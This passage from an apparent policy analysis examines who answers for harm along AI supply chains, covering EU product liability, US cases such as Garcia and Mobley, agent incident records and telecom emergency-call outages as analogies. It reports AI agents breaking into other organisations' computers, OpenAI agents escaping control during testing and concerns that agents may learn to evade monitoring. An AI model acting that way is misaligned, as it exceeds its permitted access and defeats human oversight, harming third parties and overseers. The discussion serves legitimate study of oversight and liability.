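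A recent EU prohibition separates release from use in a similar way. From 2 December 2026, the European Union bans AI systems from the market if they foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, need no significant technical modification to do so, and lack reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards include measures to correct observed or reported misuse. The supplier is responsible for the system as released, and a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. This test would give open-weight developers a reason to build in safeguards without holding them responsible for every later alteration. It would work less well if removing the safeguards was so easy that it hardly counted as a modification.

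Stopping a hosted model also does little if an open-weight model can do the same thing. One of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released a newer model a few weeks after the order and then published its weights, as Fast Company Middle East reported.

### Chains that form while an agent runs

So far, each firm could in principle list its suppliers in advance. Now suppose the triage assistant is an agent that queries an outside service about a patient's foreign medicine. That service's agent calls a third firm's translation agent, which misreads the dose. This chain exists for perhaps four seconds. The hospital has no contract with the translation firm, and the firm doesn't know its work has reached an emergency department.

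*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes clear boundaries around each system, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for the people involved. Agents strain all three assumptions. The paper also warns that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention.

Another difficulty for incident rules is that an agent's failure may not be a single event. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for a month. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Any one sale might have looked like a promotion, so the problem was visible only in the full record.

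To reconstruct the medicine error, the firms would need some common arrangements:

- a verifiable identity for each agent, linked to an organisation that answers for it
- a record of who authorised the agent and what it may do
- one reference number that passes through every call, so that separate logs fit together
- the time, software version, request and result at each step
- a contact who can receive an incident report and stop the agent

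To keep patients' data out of a shared database, each firm could keep the content of its own exchanges and share only the reference number and a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. An investigator could then follow the chain from firm to firm and request the contents from each. This would fail if one participant kept no logs, so the hospital's agent should refuse to use unidentified services for anything that affects treatment. Identifying an agent also doesn't show that it is competent, since the translation agent could have perfect credentials and still misread the dose.

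Singapore has partly done this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance that its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, to require human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, and to test agents before release and monitor them afterwards. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. An agent acting for someone should not have more permissions than that person, and the organisation should record the delegation. The framework also advises organisations to agree with model developers and tool suppliers on who is responsible for what.

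This is sound advice for agents that one organisation controls. It helps less with the translation agent, since a label such as "pharmacy department" means little to an outside firm that can't verify it. Contracts can't cover a supplier that the agent finds while working, unless the hospital restricts the agent to approved services. For triage, that restriction seems worth the lost flexibility. Even then, agents can harm an organisation that isn't party to any of the contracts, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's platform in July 2026.

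### Supervising agents while they work

Reed and colleagues conclude that reviewing failures afterwards will not be enough. One incident is weak evidence of what an agent will do next, because its behaviour can shift as it interacts with people and other systems. They propose changes in four areas.

Reed and colleagues would first use contracts to reach suppliers. A regulator can require the firms it supervises to obtain information, cooperation and access from their suppliers, as the UK's financial regulator does for outsourcing. This helps a customer that lacks bargaining power, because its competitors must ask for the same terms. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about agents, because the main risk is that an agent does something nobody predicted.

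Regulators could directly supervise a supplier that many firms depend on. Britain can already designate suppliers whose failure would threaten its financial system, and Reed and colleagues expect the few major model developers to become candidates for designation. But foreign governments may object, and a developer serving many sectors and countries could face conflicting demands. Regulators may also lack the expertise to interpret the information they receive, so Reed and colleagues suggest making the large AI providers do some of the analysis. This would use the best-informed staff, but it would also let a supplier help decide whether its own product is dangerous.

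They propose that an agent's decisions should be at least as good as a human's in the same situation. A panel of triage nurses could apply this standard to the woman's case without understanding the model. But an assistant might beat nurses on average and still make a new kind of error, such as missing heart attacks that almost any nurse would catch, so the panel should also compare results for each important group of patients.

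The most ambitious proposal is real-time oversight, in which reviewers would have immediate access to logs, test results and documentation, clear routes for raising problems and possibly the authority to suspend a system. Humans could not read so many records, so other AI systems would do most of the reviewing. A supervising system with data from all 50 hospitals could detect the missed heart attacks long before any one hospital did. But Reed and colleagues report concerns that training may lead agents to evade monitoring. If the supervising system used the same model as the triage assistant, it might also overlook the same patients.

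Error counts and alerts would usually be enough, with full records available after a warning, so live access to patients' notes would be hard to justify. A power to suspend also needs limits. In June, Anthropic received no detailed reasons for the stop and had no practical way to limit it to the users it concerned. A health regulator should be able to suspend the assistant for one group of patients or one version of the model, and should know what nurses will do during the suspension.

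## How courts and liability laws divide the loss

A regulator can suspend the triage assistant after a warning, but someone must still pay for the injuries it has helped to cause. Suppose a 52-year-old man arrives at the emergency department tired and nauseous, without chest pain. The assistant suggests low urgency and the nurse agrees. He has a heart attack during a four-hour wait and survives with permanent heart damage. His lost earnings and future care come to €1 million. He can identify the hospital, but he has probably never heard of the software company, let alone the developer.

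Liability law determines who must pay the person harmed and how the firms then share the cost. In the European Union, contracts between the firms can change how they share it but can't reduce what that person is entitled to claim.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Both make manufacturers strictly liable, meaning they must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if nobody can show they were careless. Under the new Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

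The new Directive expressly makes software a product. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The model inside the triage assistant should therefore count as a component whether the software company runs its own copy or calls the developer's servers. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news note, the Directive's recitals also treat developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers.

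| Organisation | Position under the Directive | When it must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Manufacturer of a component | The model is defective and made the assistant defective |
| Software company | Manufacturer of the product | The assistant is defective, even if the fault came from the model |
| Importer or authorised representative | Stands alongside a manufacturer based outside the EU | The manufacturer would have to pay |
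| Hospital | Usually outside the Directive | Only if it becomes a manufacturer, for example by substantially modifying the assistant |

The Directive leaves other national law in place, so the patient can still sue the hospital for careless treatment. If the hospital became a manufacturer by retraining its own copy of the assistant, it could escape liability for defects in the parts the retraining did not affect.

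The Directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by biased software would have to rely on other laws. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the triage company built on such a model, it would be liable for the model's defects and have no claim under the Directive against the model's developer. Courts will have to decide whether a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is acting commercially.

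### Evidence the patient cannot see

The patient has to prove that the assistant was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. He has no access to the model, the prompts or the test results. But if he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical evidence in a form people can understand.

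Courts must then presume some of what he needs to prove, unless the defendant shows otherwise:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
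| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

Because of the presumption about safety requirements, a company that sold an assistant without meeting the AI Act's accuracy requirements would start a liability case at a disadvantage once the Act's high-risk rules apply.

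This scheme is weak when records have been deleted, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the developer deletes prompts after 30 days and the patient sues a year later, the developer has no log to hand over, and a court might not treat that as a failure to disclose. The patient would then probably have to rely on the last presumption in the table, which requires him to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

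### A claim for €1 million

Suppose the patient sues the software company and the developer, and the hospital has done nothing wrong. The court orders disclosure, and the developer's tests show that the model rated urgency too low in 12 of 100 notes describing heart attacks without chest pain. The software company never added the rule that would have sent these patients to a senior nurse. A court could reasonably find the assistant defective and presume that the delay caused the heart damage.

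The software company can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the nurse should have caught the mistake, because the Directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. It can't avoid liability by blaming the model either, since it chose to integrate that model. Even if the fault arrived in an update after the sale, the company would probably still have to pay, because manufacturers remain liable for later defects in software within their control, and the company consented to such updates when it accepted the developer's terms.

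The developer has a better defence. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect was caused by the design of the finished product or by the instructions of that product's manufacturer. In the triage case, this defence would depend largely on what the developer had disclosed.

The developer could argue that leaving out the senior-nurse rule was a flaw in the assistant's design if it had told the software company about the 12 errors and recommended extra checks. The software company would then probably owe the whole €1 million. If the developer had known about the errors and said nothing, its defence would be much weaker, and both firms would probably be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect the full amount from either.

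The developer could also argue that a general-purpose model isn't defective just because it makes mistakes in emergency medicine. This argument would be stronger if the developer had warned customers against medical use than if it had advertised the model to hospitals.

The component maker's defence gives developers a reason to disclose faults, but it can leave the patient worse off. If the developer escapes liability and the software company can raise only €300,000 from its assets and insurance, the patient is €700,000 short. The Directive allows governments to compensate victims of insolvent firms through special schemes, but doesn't require them to.

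### How contracts move the cost

Under national law, a firm that has paid the patient can seek a contribution from the other liable firms, known as *recourse*. Suppose the developer kept quiet about the errors, and a court assigns 60% of the loss to the developer and 40% to the software company. If the software company has paid the patient the full €1 million, it can recover €600,000 from the developer.

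Two common contract terms can change this. A liability cap limits how much one firm can claim from the other. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other firm for claims by outsiders. The table assumes that both terms are valid under national law.

| Contract | Who pays the patient first | Developer's final cost | Software company's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms | Either | €600,000 | €400,000 |
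| Company can claim at most €50,000 from the developer | Software company | €50,000 | €950,000 |
| The same cap | Developer | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| Company indemnifies the developer in full | Either | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| The same indemnity, but the company can pay only €300,000 | Either | €700,000 | €300,000 |

The patient receives €1 million in every row, because the Directive prevents firms from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. The cap protects the developer only if the patient collects from the software company. A cautious developer will therefore also want an indemnity from the software company, but in the last row the indemnity is worth only what that company can pay.

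Under the Directive, a manufacturer can agree by contract to give up its right of recourse against a small software supplier. This might help a start-up that supplies a carmaker, but in the triage chain the supplier is the large firm and the manufacturer is the small one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or repair the model.

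Contracts also change the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the developer could spend €100,000 on training that would prevent €150,000 of expected injuries. If it bears 60% of the losses, the training saves it only €90,000, so it has no financial reason to do the training. If a customer that can pay fully indemnifies the developer, the training saves it nothing. The firms in Laufer and colleagues' game underinvest for a similar reason. Courts could assign more of the loss to a firm that skipped a worthwhile precaution, but an indemnity could move that loss back to the other firm.

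### Suppliers of components in American law

In the United States, these claims fall mainly under state law. In a negligence case, the patient must show that a firm owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused his injury. This could apply to a hospital that never trained its nurses to question the assistant, a software company that skipped its tests or a developer that concealed a known fault.

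Product liability asks whether the product was defective, and the *component-parts doctrine* limits how far up the chain the claim can go. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the doctrine in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A component supplier is liable in two situations:

1. The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
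2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the supplier of a sound part isn't liable for what others build with it. A steel company, for example, can't study every machine that might contain its steel. By the same reasoning, a developer would probably not be liable if its model worked as described and the software company wrote bad instructions for it. The developer might be liable if its engineers had helped design the assistant.

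This could discourage developers from working closely with integrators on safety. The *Restatement* reduces the problem, because technical advice about a component does not by itself amount to substantial participation. Many states also restrict joint and several liability, so if the software company is insolvent, the patient may be unable to collect the company's share of the damages from the developer.

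### The claim against Google in Garcia

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied the doctrine to a language model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on language models, and alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app.

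In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the content of its speech. The judge also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier, because Garcia had alleged that Google participated substantially in the integration. A separate claim that Google had aided Character Technologies was allowed to proceed. Google denied having designed or managed the app.

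At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore didn't establish that the model was defective or that Google had taken part in the integration. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so those allegations never went to trial.

The ruling suggests that close ties to an integrator can expose a developer to a lawsuit. It gives much less guidance on a developer whose only connection to the triage company is an ordinary API account.

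### Workday as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the opposite end of the supply chain, where a deployer uses a supplier's software to make decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and received only rejections. One rejection came at 1:50am, less than an hour after he applied. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

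Workday argued that the discrimination laws didn't apply to it because it was not the employer. But those laws also cover an employer's agents, in the legal sense of people or firms that act on its behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2024 ruling that allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent. The judge reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated a traditional hiring task to Workday, because its software rejected some candidates and recommended others. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

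In May 2025, she let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

Mobley's theory adds the supplier as a defendant without releasing the employers. It rests on the wording of employment laws, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a hospital. The reasoning about delegation could still be influential, because an assistant that sorts patients does a task that hospitals traditionally give to nurses, unlike software that only stores patient records.

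### Blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers all three organisations in the triage chain. Blycha and colleagues note that a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, when Air Canada tried to treat its chatbot as responsible for its own statements.

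Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or were less at fault than another firm. The software company could therefore blame the developer for a bad update.

Disputes over agents may depend mainly on what a firm could foresee. Blycha and colleagues point out that a firm needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so their unpredictability is a known risk, and a firm that deploys one can't easily use it as a defense.

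### The American dispute of 2026

Liability became central to US AI policy in autumn 2026, after several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, considered existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Legal experts told her that those laws might be too weak. Few precedents establish who pays when agents cause harm or how careful developers must be, and both the developer and the user influence what an agent does.

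The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, yet nobody at the companies had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the current statute for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, argued that after several incidents developers can no longer claim ignorance of what their agents can do. Bailey's view seems safer, because knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is entering a particular computer without permission.

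Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend that law. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions with an agent they knew or should have known could hack. Operators would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage. The bill divides responsibility by what each party controls, but it covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help the triage patient.

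Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress in testimony to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness inside a company whose records they can't see. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for firms that deploy agents could deter people from using agents if the firms have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

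The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would expose developers to product liability claims. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. This would make a deployer such as a hospital a backup source of payment. The Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model, and would allow joint and several liability along the chain of firms.

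### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents that included its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it is seeking penalties and changes in OpenAI's conduct, not damages for Hugging Face. By contrast, Florida's June suit against OpenAI included product liability claims and named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

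California's case depends heavily on foreseeability. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, left out safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions.

No court has yet decided whether these allegations amount to violations of the law. The case could clarify what precautions a developer must take when testing agents. It will probably reveal little about how to divide a loss between firms, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents.

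### Proof, payment and insurance

Liability has advantages over rules set in advance. Lawmakers don't have to identify the best precaution, because firms that expect to pay for harm have a reason to look for it. Courts can also apply general principles to products that no legislator anticipated, which Ohm praised as the genius of the common law. A successful claim also compensates the patient, which an inspection or a fine does not.

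Liability gives firms too little incentive to take care when they can escape lawsuits or can't pay for all the harm they cause. This strengthens the case for regulating safety directly (Shavell, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, 1984).

Firms can easily escape lawsuits when victims don't know what harmed them. Suppose the assistant contributes to ten injuries a year, each costing €1 million, but only one patient connects his injury with the software and wins. The firms then pay €1 million for €10 million of harm, so they have no financial reason to spend €2 million on a precaution that would prevent all ten injuries. The EU's presumptions help people who sue, but a victim who never suspects the software won't sue. Even official investigators can struggle to get evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

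Limited assets further weaken the incentive to take precautions. Suppose a small company's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €1 billion in damage, so the expected harm is €1 million a year. If the company has only €2 million, it can't lose more than that, and its expected payment is €2,000 a year. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by €500,000 a year but save the company only €1,000. Joint liability can help by giving a richer developer a reason to monitor its customers, unless the developer has a complete defence.

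Compulsory insurance could also help, because an insurer can charge more for dangerous products or refuse to cover them. But some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some business policies. A triage company could therefore promise its developer a full indemnity and then find that its own policy excludes the claim. Specialist AI insurance exists, but a small integrator may find it expensive, and insurers have few past losses to base prices on.

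Some harms are too large for any firm or insurer to cover. The Future of Life Institute proposes making developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable if those systems cause a catastrophe, so claimants would not need to prove negligence or a defect. American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. But payments cannot restore lost lives, and a developer that would go bankrupt after a €2 trillion disaster has no additional financial reason to prevent a €20 trillion one.

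For such risks, precautions have to be taken before any harm occurs. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft bill that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

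Replacing safety duties with liability could also make lawsuits harder to win. The triage patient's case is stronger if the law requires accuracy tests, logs and a written account of the model's known faults. Without those duties, a developer that tested less would have fewer damaging documents to disclose.

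## Telecoms: tested connections and an emergency-call duty on every carrier

Telephone regulators have supervised both a single company that did nearly everything and chains of firms that each handle part of a call. For most of the twentieth century, the American network belonged mainly to the Bell System, a group of companies under AT&T. Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* puts Bell's share before its break-up in the 1980s at more than 85% of local service, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of telephone equipment.

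### From control of every device to a test at the socket

Bell banned customers from connecting equipment it had not supplied to its lines. It argued that the network worked as one system, so a badly made device could injure a repair worker or disrupt other people's calls. Bell concluded that the company responsible for the network had to control everything connected to it.

Two inventions undermined this argument. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, upheld Bell's ban on it. In 1956 a federal appeals court disagreed, noting that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The Carterfone linked a two-way radio to the telephone network through a cradle that held an ordinary handset, with no electrical connection. In 1968 the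 FCC struck down the general ban, though telephone companies could still guard against devices that caused actual harm.

AT&T then required customers with outside equipment to rent a protective device from the telephone company, which kept Bell in control of the connection. In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, Part 68 of its rules, to replace this arrangement. A manufacturer had a sample tested, and if it passed, customers could plug that model straight into a standard socket. Testers dropped the equipment and exposed it to electrical surges, then checked that it didn't put dangerous voltages or excessively strong signals on the line.

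Part 68 defines harm narrowly, as electrical hazards to the telephone company's staff, damage to the company's equipment, billing faults, and worse service for people who are not on the call. A telephone with terrible sound could pass. Because the definition is so narrow, a laboratory can test a device without knowing who will use it or why.

Lawrence reports that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and credits the opening of the network with new products such as the answering machine and the computer modem. The doubling came before Part 68, so it is evidence for lifting the ban, not for the tests. But the tests showed that a regulator could protect a network without letting its owner choose every device.

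### The path of an emergency call

A device that passes Part 68 won't damage the network, but an emergency call also has to reach someone who can send help. After the Bell System broke up, several firms might handle one call to 911, the US emergency number:

1. The caller's own telephone company picks up the call from the handset.
2. It passes the call to a 911 service provider, which may hire a contractor to do the routing.
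3. The routing hub works out which call centre serves the caller's location.
4. The call travels to that centre, where a dispatcher answers.

Internet telephone companies were not part of this system at first. In early 2005, a teenager in Texas whose parents had been shot dialled 911 on an internet phone and reached a recording. Later that year, the FCC ordered every internet telephone service that could make calls to and receive calls from ordinary numbers to deliver 911 calls to the right emergency centre, with the caller's location and number. Companies had 120 days to comply. They could build their own connections or hire another company to provide them, but they remained responsible in either case.

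The FCC did this without deciding whether these firms were legally telephone companies. It considered what the service did and what someone making an emergency call would expect of it.

### Six hours without 911

By 2014, a 911 call in Washington State could travel to a hub in Colorado or Florida and back before a local dispatcher answered. The older system had used about ten switches inside the state. The state's 911 provider, CenturyLink, had contracted the routing to Intrado, which performed some 911 function for more than half of the country's call centres.

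Intrado's Colorado hub numbered every call bound for a centre on an older type of line. According to the FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), the software had a preset maximum for these numbers. Late on 9 April the count reached the maximum and the software stopped assigning lines, so these calls did not get through. The outage affected 81 call centres serving more than 11 million people in seven states, and over 6,600 calls failed. In Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, nearly nine in ten calls failed. Nobody appears to have died as a result.

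| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:54pm | The counter reaches its limit and calls begin to fail |
| 12:54am | The first alarms go off at Intrado's hub, labelled "low level" |
| 12:58am | CenturyLink notifies Intrado after call centres report trouble |
| 1:35am | A county call centre tells Frontier, a local telephone company, that calls are failing |
| About 2:00am | Intrado begins to understand how widespread the problem is |
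| By 2:20am | AT&T is receiving alarms, and later traces the failures to Intrado's network |
| 2:45am | TCS, a contractor, alerts the internet telephone provider Comcast, and they reroute Comcast's calls |
| About 6:00am | Intrado switches to its Florida hub and service returns almost at once |

Intrado had a working backup throughout the outage. The Colorado hub issued thousands of alarms, but it classed them as "low level", a default setting that an administrator had accepted, and grouped them into a summary. Alarms at that level didn't trigger the automatic switch to the Florida backup. A separate 911 outage in Oregon also misled the engineers for several hours.

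The firms that dealt with callers and call centres could see even less. Frontier could not see into CenturyLink's or Intrado's systems. Washington's call centres had no contract with Intrado, so they rang CenturyLink, where some waited on hold for half an hour. CenturyLink sent a mass email, but one county reported that many of the addresses were wrong. CenturyLink maintained that it had kept the centres informed. In California, where Verizon was the provider, none of the affected call centres noticed the outage at the time, and they learned of it from the FCC's investigators.

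Afterwards, Intrado told the FCC that its contracts with customers prevented it from assembling a full account for the call centres or the regulator. In that case, contracts partly set the accountability horizon. A regional emergency authority in Colorado replied that if contracts stop firms from cooperating during an outage, regulators must make rules that require cooperation. AI developers' confidentiality clauses could cause the same problem, and the same remedy would work.

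TCS detected the problem even though it couldn't see inside Intrado's hub. It gave Comcast routing instructions for each emergency call and normally then received a location query from the centre that answered. Its system raised an alarm when it received far fewer queries than it had given instructions, and TCS could tell from the shortfall that calls were entering the hub but not leaving it.

### Who paid for the outage

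The FCC (2015) settled with CenturyLink and Intrado a year later, having already settled with Verizon. It said the amounts for CenturyLink and Intrado reflected how many call centres each served. The last column divides each penalty by the number of affected centres.

| Firm | Affected call centres it served directly | Penalty | Penalty per centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenturyLink | 63 | $16 million | $254,000 |
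| Verizon | 13 | $3.4 million | $262,000 |
| Intrado | 5 | $1.4 million | $280,000 |

Intrado's software played a part in the failure at all 81 centres, as Telecompetitor's *CenturyLink 911 Outage Fine a TDM to IP Cautionary Tale* pointed out, but Intrado paid only for the places where it was the direct provider, which came to less than 7% of the total. CenturyLink said a vendor's equipment had failed, according to Next TV's *CenturyLink to Pay Record FCC 911 Outage Fine*. This was true, but CenturyLink still paid the largest 911 penalty the FCC had ever imposed. Their contract would determine whether CenturyLink could recover any of the money from Intrado, and the same would apply to the triage company and its developer.

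All three firms had to adopt plans for finding risks, detecting outages and promptly warning call centres. They also had to supervise their subcontractors more closely and keep call centres' contact details up to date. Intrado separately created an alarm based on the percentage of calls successfully processed over 15 minutes, whatever the cause of the failures. It also arranged for calls that one hub can't process to go automatically to another. The FCC thought Intrado's changes would most likely have prevented the outage. Its rules had long required firms to notify call centres of outages "as soon as possible". In December 2013, a few months before the outage, it had adopted a rule giving 911 service providers such as CenturyLink and Intrado 30 minutes from discovering an outage to notify call centres. In 2022 it extended that limit to the companies that supply callers' own phone service.

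Failures continued after the penalties. In August 2018, a 65-minute outage again involved CenturyLink and Intrado's business, by then trading as West Safety Communications. The two firms agreed to pay a combined $575,000, according to RCR Wireless' *CenturyLink, West Safety Comms agree to $575,000 fine over 911 outage*. The FCC's *August 1, 2018 911 Outage* decree set CenturyLink's share at $400,000. The FCC investigated both firms again over a September 2020 outage and closed the cases with *In the Matter of Intrado Safety Communications, Inc* (2021) and *In the Matter of CenturyLink, Inc. nka Lumen Technologies, Inc* (2021).

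One reason may be that call centres can't easily leave a poor provider. The 2014 inquiry found that few suppliers are qualified and that switching is expensive, so market pressure alone was unlikely to keep the service reliable. A hospital that has trained its nurses on one triage assistant would be in a similar position.

### Optus and the missing diversion

Optus, Australia's second-largest carrier, had hired Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls. The first fifteen upgrades went smoothly, but during the sixteenth, early on 18 September 2025, an engineer took a firewall out of service without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but calls to Triple Zero (000), the emergency number, did not. The failure lasted almost 14 hours and affected 605 callers. About three-quarters of their calls could not connect. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage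 found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) linked two deaths to the outage.

Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former infrastructure executive, who found at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia. Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions. Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that left out the diversion, and three Nokia engineers reviewed it without noticing the omission. Alerts went off at both companies during the work. Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had caused a false alarm, while Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the alerts were connected to the upgrade but didn't follow up.

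Customers also rang Optus to say they couldn't reach Triple Zero. Nobody had told the call centre of an outage, so it looked for faults in the callers' phones or the nearby network. The two firms took about 13 hours to recognise the problem, according to the review quoted in Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*.

Telstra, the rival carrier that answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, did not notice the outage either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reported that it answers about 32,000 of these calls on an average day, so the 605 callers were roughly 3% of the number it would expect in 14 hours. Optus's own monitoring added up emergency calls nationally, which hid a collapse in a few states. Optus later texted Telstra that about ten calls were affected, then sent an email to a mistyped address. The government heard a similar figure and learned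 the full impact the next afternoon, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Opening Statement* to a Senate inquiry.

An earlier fix by Optus may have made matters worse. Some Google phones had trouble retrying failed emergency calls, so Optus had cut the time its network spent attempting each call from 600 seconds to 10. Other Australian carriers allowed 150 to 600. Similarly, an AI integrator that changes its product to work around one model's fault could create a weakness that appears only when something else breaks.

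Schott blamed a lack of care and said staff had not followed the process. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, objects that the engineer followed the procedure that colleagues had chosen and approved. The engineer isolated the firewall out of caution, although similar upgrades had not required it. The review did not establish why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure. The objection seems right, because Optus can discipline everyone involved and still have the wrong procedure on file. The post also praises the review for examining the contract between the firms, which Schott found largely transactional.

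### Australia's response

ACMA, the Australian telecoms regulator, sued Optus Mobile in July 2026 even though Nokia had a part in the failure (ACMA 2026). It alleges that, on 1,005 occasions, Optus Mobile breached its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the correct end point. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in theory. Optus had already said in its results statement that it "accepts full accountability" (Optus 2026).

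The main institutional change is a Triple Zero Custodian, an office in the infrastructure department that oversees the emergency call from end to end. The Department of Infrastructure's *Review into the Optus outage of 8 November 2023* had recommended one. SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reported that the reforms passed the lower house only after the 2025 outage. Updated emergency-call rules were also late. Opposition senator Sarah Henderson's *Senate inquiry to uncover the truth on catastrophic Optus triple zero outage* notes that officials registered them in April 2025, but they took effect on 1 November.

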